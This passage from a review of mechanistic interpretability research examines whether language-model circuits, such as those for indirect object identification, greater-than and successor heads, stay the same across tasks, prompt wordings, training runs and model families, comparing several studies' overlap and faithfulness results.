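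The test may therefore have removed too much to reveal any specificity in the Gemma circuits, which are over 90% MLP blocks. But the gap was also close to zero in the two Llama models, whose circuits are mostly attention heads, and for nearly all tasks in all five models when Li and Subramani halved the size of the example circuits.

They also defined each task's circuit as the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then removed only those that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. If these exclusive components carried out the task-specific steps of a pipeline, removing them should harm their own task most. On five of the six tasks, removing them harmed other tasks about as much or more. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Addition is the only one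 of the six tasks that requires calculation, so it may depend on numerical components that the rest don't need. This would fit Lan and colleagues' finding that sequences and arithmetic depend on some of the same heads.

### What the neuron results mean

A model could have a median neuron reuse of 3.9% and still follow the same procedure across addition problems or across science questions, because that procedure could use different neurons for different inputs. In the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found, each neuron that adds numbers responds to a small range of numbers, so 12 + 15 and 61 + 34 should use many different neurons even if the procedure is the same.

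IOI was the exception at the neuron level, where removing its circuit left accuracy unchanged. One possible reason is that this analysis leaves out attention heads, where the steps of IOI take place in the original account. Li and Subramani found another reason when they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoder features but describe the residual stream instead of an MLP. Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top 10% of features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The most consistent features in a circuit can therefore contribute little to solving the task.

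In Gemma 2 2B, features behaved much like neurons, even though they are supposed to correspond to meaningful properties. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components, and features were about as task-specific as neurons. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, which makes them easier to interpret, but they did not remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity.

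Changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. To show that two tasks share a circuit, researchers therefore have to use the same method for both, and should preferably repeat the comparison with a second method.

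### A shared algorithm or general machinery

Li and Subramani argue that Merullo, Lan, Mondorf and their respective colleagues treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. This criticism applies most clearly to Lan and colleagues, who compared against random heads. It applies less to Mondorf and colleagues, who studied much finer units than whole heads and showed that the copy circuit fails exactly where the swap task requires something other than copying.

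Merullo and colleagues have the best answer to it. Their control tasks shared far fewer heads with IOI and Colored Objects than those two shared with each other. More importantly, they changed what a few heads attended to and found the predicted response in other heads, so the evidence does not rest on overlap. But they did not check whether the same heads are necessary for unrelated tasks. They also looked only for attention heads in the two main circuits, so they would have missed the kind of sharing that Li and Subramani found most often.

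That kind of sharing is clearest in Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. Another attends to the tokens relevant to the task, such as digits in addition, true and false values in Boolean logic, and names in IOI. Its role is stable across tasks, but "attends to the relevant tokens" is a much more general description than "name mover". A researcher who had studied this head only on IOI might well have given it a label about names.

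Circuits for different tasks can overlap because they share an algorithm or because they share more basic processing, and the same circuit can show both. In GPT-2 medium, the mover and inhibition heads seem to implement a shared algorithm for choosing among items in a prompt, while the MLP blocks that most tasks depend on seem to do more basic work, such as putting tokens into a usable form. An overlap score counts both kinds of reuse together. Reuse is also a practical problem for model editing, because changing a weight matrix that many tasks use may affect all of them.

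Li and Subramani add that low specificity is a defect only if the circuits for different tasks ought to be distinct. Training may instead favour reusable operations, and this reuse could be how models generalise. For instance, a model can learn from examples in a new prompt because the operations it already uses to retrieve and link information also work on material it has never seen. Merullo and colleagues similarly hope that a fairly small number of general building blocks will explain much of what language models do. On this view, the components that circuits share deserve as much study as those that differ. So far, the study of shared components covers three attention heads in one model, and Li and Subramani left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

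## Changes in the circuit when the prompt changes

The prompts can also change while the task stays the same. Suppose two searches for the IOI circuit in the same model find different circuits. The second search may have used a new sample of names and places, which changed whether some borderline edges were included. The new prompts may have been worded differently, so that the same steps had to read names from other positions. Or the model may have chosen the name in a different way. All three reduce the overlap between the circuits, but only the last, a change in the computation itself, would make the pipeline explanation wrong for the new prompts.

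### Prompts built to defeat the IOI algorithm

Wang and colleagues summarised the IOI circuit as a simple algorithm: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. In their DoubleIO prompts, they inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time ("Mary sat on a bench"). They then compared GPT-2 small with the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

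| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still gives Mary a higher probability than John on the new prompts, although by a smaller margin. On DoubleIO, its logit difference makes Mary about eight times as probable as John. The circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain, which is surprising because it should have failed.

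Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers evaluate circuits, and call it "S2 Hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject, John). Researchers run a circuit alone by replacing every path outside it with an average. Only John occurs twice in ordinary IOI prompts, so in the original circuit the second "John" is the only word with a path through the duplicate-token and induction heads to the end of the prompt. On a DoubleIO prompt, the averaging therefore removes the information that Mary also occurs twice, and the circuit suppresses only John, the wrong answer.

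Attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much. The circuit gets the answer on the new prompts in a way that the model does not, so its accuracy alone does not show that it generalises.

To find out what the model does, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the second "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The resulting circuits reached 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The extra edges make the circuit worse at the task but more faithful to the model, because they restore a competing signal that also makes the full model worse at the task. Both circuits keep all 26 heads of the original.

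This complete reuse is partly a result of the procedure. Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one, so an edge that the model had stopped using would have stayed in the circuit. Their path patching is better evidence, because they started again from the output and considered every head in the model. They found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new ones.

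The heads' roles and most of the connections between them therefore carry over, but the algorithm does not. The rule "remove the name that occurs twice" cannot select a name when both occur twice, yet the model still favours Mary. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 may explain part of this, because they attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when Mary comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues did not explain how the model selects which name to suppress.

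### New examples with the same wording

To attribute a change in a circuit to the prompt's wording, we need to know how much the circuit changes without any rewording. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this for circuits that EAP-IG finds, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural subject).

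The main test was bootstrap resampling. It used 100 new datasets drawn from the original with replacement, so each dataset repeated some examples and omitted others. The circuits found on these datasets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. When the prompts were paraphrased instead, the average overlap was 0.799.

Jaccard scores are lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common. If each circuit has $n$ edges and they share $s$, then

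$$J = \frac{s}{2n - s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2nJ}{1+J}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at an overlap of 0.561, and about 89 at 0.799.

These results suggest that new examples disturb a circuit more than new wording does, which would be odd. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, whose circuits were on average the most stable under resampling. But the gap is even wider on the five combinations of model and task for which they list both results, where the averages are about 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

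But the circuits also differ in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of examples, and those from paraphrased prompts on 16%. Resampling alone shouldn't cause so large a difference, so the two experiments probably differed in something else, perhaps the dataset they started from. The 0.561 is a good reason to distrust a circuit found on a single dataset, but the two averages don't show that wording matters less than sampling.

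Small circuits make the scores more volatile. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the search gave IOI circuits with 3 to 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 0.71.

Some of the instability comes from the model and some from the method used to find the circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small, one example at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average, so an edge that matters a lot for one sentence may matter little for the next. EAP's estimates of these effects varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average.

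Better estimates can reduce the part that comes from the search. EAP-IG weights the gradients equally along the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP, which divides the way into $K$ steps and weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m(x^{k})}{\partial a}\,\bigl(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\bigr),$$

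where $m$ is the metric, $x^k$ the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ the activation at that point. If an activation changes mostly in one step, the gradient in that step is the one that counts, and a plain average dilutes it. When Wu and colleagues ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts, the CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and sometimes more.

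Circuits that differ from one search to the next may still share a stable core of edges. Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the search settings together and obtained 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The two most common edges run from MLP 10 to the logits (92% of the circuits) and from MLP 9 to MLP 10 (89%), and both are prominent in Hanna and colleagues' explanation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling to be called stable. They add that this score counts every edge equally, so a circuit with an important stable core could still fall below the threshold.

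### New wording

To test whether wording affects circuits, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written with several templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Sampling cannot easily explain this, because new examples of the same template gave similar circuits. The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and on the other two tasks, IOI and greater-than, as they did in the sparse models.

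People can word a task in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. If so, editing a circuit to control a model's behaviour might not work on wordings the editor had not tried. In one example, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

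That single case is their most direct evidence that a difference in wording changes what a circuit does. Their overlap scores compare which edges rank highest, so when two groups of templates share almost no edges, the model may be carrying out two different computations or the same computation through different edges.

Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would be practical, but it would automatically make every circuit valid for its whole task. To assess generalisation, we would still need to find out how many of the prompts that people regard as one task use the same circuit.

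### The same heads with different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined what the components send one another when the wording changes. Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends where it does on a single prompt, which attribution graphs leave out. It starts from the head's query-key matrix and splits it into separate channels with a singular value decomposition:

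$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}, \qquad x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^{T} x_i)(v_k^{T} x_j).$$

A channel adds a lot to the attention score when the destination position $i$ contains much of the direction $u_k$ and the source position $j$ contains much of its partner $v_k$. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream at each position into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output into its parts along the channel directions. Each part is a candidate signal.
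2. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention weight.
3. Remove the strongest candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The signals removed so far become the head's incoming edges.
4. Repeat this for the heads that sent those signals.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompts can't influence the circuit. It does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

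Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, and compared them by the signals they contain. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording within them. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller clusters that followed the wording. The kind of prompt change that most affects the circuit therefore depends on the model.

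The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many components, including head 9.9, one of the name movers. But the signals that this head receives at the final "to" point in partly opposite directions for the two name orders (their cosine similarity is negative). In one prompt, Jack and Kelly appear in that order, and Jack then gives someone a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the correct name comes first, the signals seem to be more general cues about parallel or repeated structures.

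Franco and colleagues regard these as distinct mechanisms for finding the name, but a single mechanism is a simpler explanation that also fits. Wang and colleagues found that the early heads in this circuit mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. If one mechanism sends that position, its signal must differ between the two name orders, just as one variable takes different values. The signals for "first" and "second" could easily point in opposite directions.

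Swapping the signals between the two name orders would help to show whether they are two values of one variable. This would be likely if head 9.9 then attended to the wrong name in both cases. Wang and colleagues' experiment with misleading pointers favours this simpler explanation, although it did not isolate the signals that reach head 9.9.

The descriptions of the signals are also tentative. A language model wrote and graded them, and 63% passed a statistical test of interpretability in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

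Circuits for different languages also share heads but differ in their signals. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The components were largely the same in all four languages. When they compared signals as well, the circuits clustered first by name order, then by language within each name order. A rule about name order therefore seems to apply across languages, although each language also has its own signals.

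Circuits were more alike for more closely related languages. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with differences in syntax and at 0.88 with distance in the family tree of languages. The figures were similar for Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that six pairs are very few. Three of the four languages are Romance languages, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between English and the rest.

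### Different edges with the same function

None of these overlap scores shows whether two circuits with different edges do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which the rule and the prompt layout stay fixed and only the rarity of the words varies. Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model then has to produce the target word.

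They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. In each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times per condition, drawing new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits are only slightly specialised by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits for different frequency bands and 0.385 between circuits for the same band. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models and was statistically reliable. Word frequency therefore influences which edges ACDC selects, but most of the difference between two circuits appears even when the frequency band is the same.

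To see whether the band-specific edges do band-specific work, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions share. They added the edges found for one band only, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

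In Pythia-1.4B, edges that supposedly belonged to one band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 points on the others. Transfer efficiency was 97% in this model and 81% in the smallest model. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. So these edges matter for copying words in general rather than just within one band.

Repeated searches on the same band gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on test prompts from another draw as on those from its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such differences "phantom specialization". They argue that several edges can do the same job, so small differences in the data determine which of them a search keeps.

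If each search keeps a different selection of interchangeable edges, few of those edges will appear in every circuit, and keeping only the edges common to all the circuits will discard much of the shared mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions recovered just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges shared by three or four conditions made up at least 99% of the shortfall in every model above 70 million parameters.

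### Would the tests detect a real difference?

A failure to find specialised circuits is informative only if the tests can detect them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table.

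The same tests gave very different results on these six models. Overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but two ways of copying that use mostly the same attention heads would be much harder to tell apart.

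Other checks support the main result. EAP-IG selected largely different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also worked about equally well on all bands, scoring at most 4.6 points higher on their own band. On subject-verb agreement with nouns of different frequency, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99%, and circuits did better on their own band by a statistically reliable margin in only one of the five models, where the difference was 1.9 points.

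However, the circuits are not full substitutes for one another. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in the others. The agreement task fits this explanation, since its rare-word circuits are not consistently larger and the asymmetry reverses in four of the five models.

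In another experiment, they copied the residual stream at the end of one prompt into another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it seems, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the activations may already contain the answer. An answer could transfer between prompts however the model computed it.

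The tests could still have missed small advantages on a circuit's own frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Their circuits also consist of edges between whole components and do not specify the token position at which an edge matters or the features it carries, so the researchers make no claim about specialisation at those finer levels. The one effect of frequency they did find is that the correct answer emerges in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

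### Keeping edges or keeping components

Whether a test can reveal such differences depends on which edges it keeps when it runs a circuit alone. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and a search selects one. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and ablates the other 99, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the edges that all five conditions share at both the edge level and the source level. Accuracy was 12–62% at the edge level and 51–99% at the source level. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where nearly all of the apparent performance came from edges that ACDC had not selected for this shared core.

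Source-level evaluation also makes circuits look more alike. If one circuit selects a head's edge to MLP 9 and another selects the same head's edge to MLP 10, evaluating either circuit keeps both edges. The two circuits then perform similarly, whether or not the selected edges have the same function. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at the source level, including Merullo and colleagues' comparison of IOI and Colored Objects.

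Keeping whole heads, as those studies do, is a fair way to test whether certain heads perform the task. But it cannot support a claim about how the heads are connected, which a pipeline explanation also includes.

Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between wordings because they divide by the full model's effect. When the model barely prefers the right answer, that effect is close to zero and the score can become very large. Wu and colleagues found prompts like this on which faithfulness was off by as much as 20, even though they had searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. The TripleIO score of 2.59 is a milder case. The original circuit does about as well there as on ordinary IOI prompts, but the full model does much worse, which raises the ratio. Reporting both logit differences alongside the ratio shows which one changed.

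### Why the results conflict only in part

The five studies seem to range from complete reuse to almost no overlap, but they changed different things and compared the circuits in different ways:

| Study | What changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Extra mentions of the correct name | Heads, and edges at particular words | All heads reused, 10 or 20 edges added |
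| Méloux and colleagues | Sampled examples, or wording | Edges, averaged over a dataset | Overlap of 0.561 or 0.799 |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording or language | Signals on each prompt | Shared heads, partly different signals |
| Wu and colleagues | Wording | Highest-ranked edges on each prompt | Almost no overlap between two groups of templates |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Edges, and accuracy on other bands | Different edges, similar function |

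Circuits that differ under one unit of comparison can match under another. The edges that Nainani and colleagues added start from one particular word, the second "Mary", whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues keep or delete an edge for all positions at once. Under the latter method, the added edges would probably not count as new, because the same heads already receive input from the second "John". Neither study's method would detect a new signal on an existing edge, like the one Franco and colleagues found at head 9.9.

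Averaging has a similar effect. An edge that matters for only one template can rank high on prompts that use that template but low in an average over many templates. Averaged circuits can therefore overlap heavily even when the circuits of individual prompts overlap little. This may partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, while Wu and colleagues found almost none between their two groups. The two studies also used different paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues report their two groups on the agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

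Rewording a prompt also changes more than switching to rarer words does. It can move the relevant words, put other words between them or provide different grammatical cues, any of which could require different steps. So although the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues show that low overlap is not enough to conclude that the computations differ, they don't show that the two groups of templates use the same computation.

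The natural next test would be to run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts, at the edge level. The closest existing evidence comes from Hanna and colleagues, whose greater-than circuit still worked well on two rewordings but much less well on a rising series of numbers. This suggests that a circuit can keep working after considerable rewording and still fail on prompts that seem to call for the same operation.

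High accuracy on the new prompts would not be enough to show that the circuit explains how the full model handles them, because S2 Hacking also produced high accuracy. A researcher would also have to check that the circuit fails where the full model fails, and that its heads attend to the same words as they do in the full model.

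## Comparisons across model sizes, families and training runs

Head numbers don't carry over between models, so before asking whether a second model contains a circuit, researchers have to decide what would count as finding it there. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" between models:

| Axis | What has to match |
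|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components |
| Positional | Its layer, either by number or as a fraction of the model's depth |
| Developmental | When it appears during training |
| Configurational | The region of weight space or activation space it occupies |

A pipeline explanation makes claims about function and relations. Trott considers function the only axis that must match for two circuits to count as doing the same thing, and treats the other axes as further evidence. That standard is too low for a pipeline, because two models could have components with the same roles but connect them differently.

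### New random seeds

The smallest change is to train the same architecture on the same data with a new random seed. Trott did this comparison for previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with their keys. The test covered nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from English stories and gave every head $h$ the score

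$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

which is the average share of its attention that goes to the preceding token in a sentence of $n$ tokens.

Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens) in all four sizes. In larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

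Trott also found that the growth curves of these scores had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. These correlations are limited evidence of similar development, since any two curves that start near zero, rise and level off will be strongly correlated. The curves also begin to rise at the same point in training, which is better evidence, but few of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so it is hard to tell when the rise ends.

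The test measures where heads attend but does not show whether later heads use what those heads write. It therefore provides evidence for the developmental axis but very little for the two axes that a pipeline depends on. The small networks that learned group operations are a reason for caution, because they learned different sets of circuits for the same task when trained from different seeds.

### One family through training

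*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested what the heads do as well as when they appear. The study also used Pythia, which has 154 saved checkpoints per model across 300 billion training tokens. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and choosing a pronoun that fits a name ("he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"). At each checkpoint of the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

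The components appeared at similar times across model sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", formed around the same time, and greater-than performance improved immediately afterwards. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which Tigges and colleagues tested only for behaviour, learned IOI about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

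This timing fits the idea that these heads produce the behaviour. But every Pythia model trains on the same dataset, so the shared schedule may depend on how often the data contain useful examples. Tigges and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

### The heads change but the stages remain

Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0's successor behaviour became stronger. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout. A list of the heads in a circuit can therefore become outdated even within a single training run.

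To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three stages and used path patching to measure a ratio for each:

1. Of all the heads' direct effect on the logits, how much comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that is already a likely prediction?
2. Of all the heads' effect on the name movers, how much comes from S-inhibition heads?
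3. Of all the heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads, how much comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

If a model switched to a different algorithm, at least one ratio should drop. None changed dramatically once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads gained or lost a role. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. This held from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.)

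These ratios depend on how Tigges and colleagues assigned heads to roles, and some of their criteria were lenient. A head could qualify as a name mover if its output-value matrix put the original name among the top five logits in more than 10% of cases, whereas GPT-2 small's name movers did so in more than 95%. For the earliest stage, a head needed only to have an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and pass a manual check. A ratio of 50% also means that heads with unknown roles account for half of a stage's effect. So there is good evidence that the three stages persist, but they may not be the whole mechanism.

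The circuits also differed in wiring. The Pythia-160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while those of the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads improved IOI performance in Pythia, as the negative mover did in GPT-2 medium, but hurt it in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already likely predictions when these heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. A head can thus perform the same operation in two models but have opposite effects on the answer, depending on what earlier heads have written.

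### More heads in each role

Larger models also had circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to spread a role over more heads. A diagram with one box per role could stay the same while the number of heads in each box grows.

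Bayat Makou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their word-copying task. Their circuits kept 29 to 32% of the edges in Pythia-70M but only 2.5 to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. However, the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the larger model has about 65 times as many possible edges. Its circuits therefore contain about six times as many edges as the smaller model's, which makes them harder for a person to inspect even though they are a smaller share of the model.

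### Successor heads in three families

All this evidence comes from Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training data. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for one role in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and found it in all three families.

Their test uses the weights alone. It sends a token such as "Monday" through the embedding, the first MLP, one head's output-value matrix and the unembedding:

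$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

A head passes the test on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens in eight lists, which include numerals, number words, days, months and letters. Because the test needs no prompts, prompt wording can't affect the comparison between models. But the numerals from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the items, so a head that could increment only numerals might qualify.

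Heads can play the same role through different mechanisms, so it matters that Gould and colleagues also studied how the head works. In Pythia-1.4B, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP and found "mod-10 features", which represent the last digit of a token's position in its sequence. One such feature is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February". A linear probe trained only on numerals correctly predicted this digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists.

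Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth". Edits that moved to a larger digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Moving to a smaller digit worked much less well because the head is biased towards later items in a sequence, which the mod-10 features do not explain. The edits also failed for days and letters. Gould and colleagues report similar number representations in other models, so the heads share part of their mechanism as well as their role, but the features do not fully describe that mechanism even in Pythia-1.4B.

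The name "successor head" also describes only part of what the head does. Gould and colleagues measured how much the same Pythia head reduced the model's loss on 128 random passages from its training data. Succession accounted for 38.2% of this reduction. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier words and promoted items further along a sequence, and 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these descriptions. Finding successor heads in two models therefore doesn't guarantee that the heads have the same other functions or belong to the same larger circuits.

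### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared a longer chain of steps across model families. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and every model answered at least 98% correctly. They swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompts, then patched each head's output from the original prompt into the corrupted run. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference for "Yes" or "No".

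In the four Qwen models, Bhardia and colleagues found one or two heads in a middle or late layer that seem to write the result of the comparison. They then looked at the two directions in which the residual stream varied most. "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped along these directions before the layer with these heads and were clearly separate after it. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the prompts had begun to separate before the layer of the highest-scoring head. The researchers conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while the other two compute the answer earlier and across more heads.

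Their own results support only part of this conclusion:

| Model | Highest head score | Second-highest | Strongest edge between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | Not measured |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | Not measured |

Gemma's scores look spread out, with no head scoring far above the rest. But the top head in Llama-3-8B scores about as high as the top head in Qwen2.5-7B, and its lead over the second-highest head is larger. By this measure, Llama's computation is at least as localised as that of the largest Qwen model.

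The Qwen models are also more alike in their important heads than in the wiring between them. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 sends a signal to both important heads in layer 24. Similarly, head 15.9 in Qwen3-1.7B feeds two heads in layer 17. The strongest edges are much weaker in the two larger Qwen models, so the evidence for this shared wiring comes mainly from the two smallest.

The edge from head 20.12 also complicates the claim that the signal first appears in layer 24. Patching this edge changes the answer, so the model must already hold some relevant information by layer 20, perhaps the digits themselves or a partial comparison. A plot of only the two directions of greatest variance could easily miss this information, so Qwen may differ from Llama more in how prominent the signal is than in when it appears.

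The comparison between families has two further weaknesses. Llama and Gemma were the largest models and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned, so the differences might come from size or tuning instead of family. Bhardia and colleagues did not run path patching in these two models because they had no clear set of heads to test as receivers. They acknowledge that a circuit could still exist there in a more distributed form.

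In all six models, patching the first digit of either number changed the answer, as it should when the first digit usually decides which number is larger. This similarity is in the information the models use, and many different circuits could use the same information.

### Other families and mixture-of-experts models

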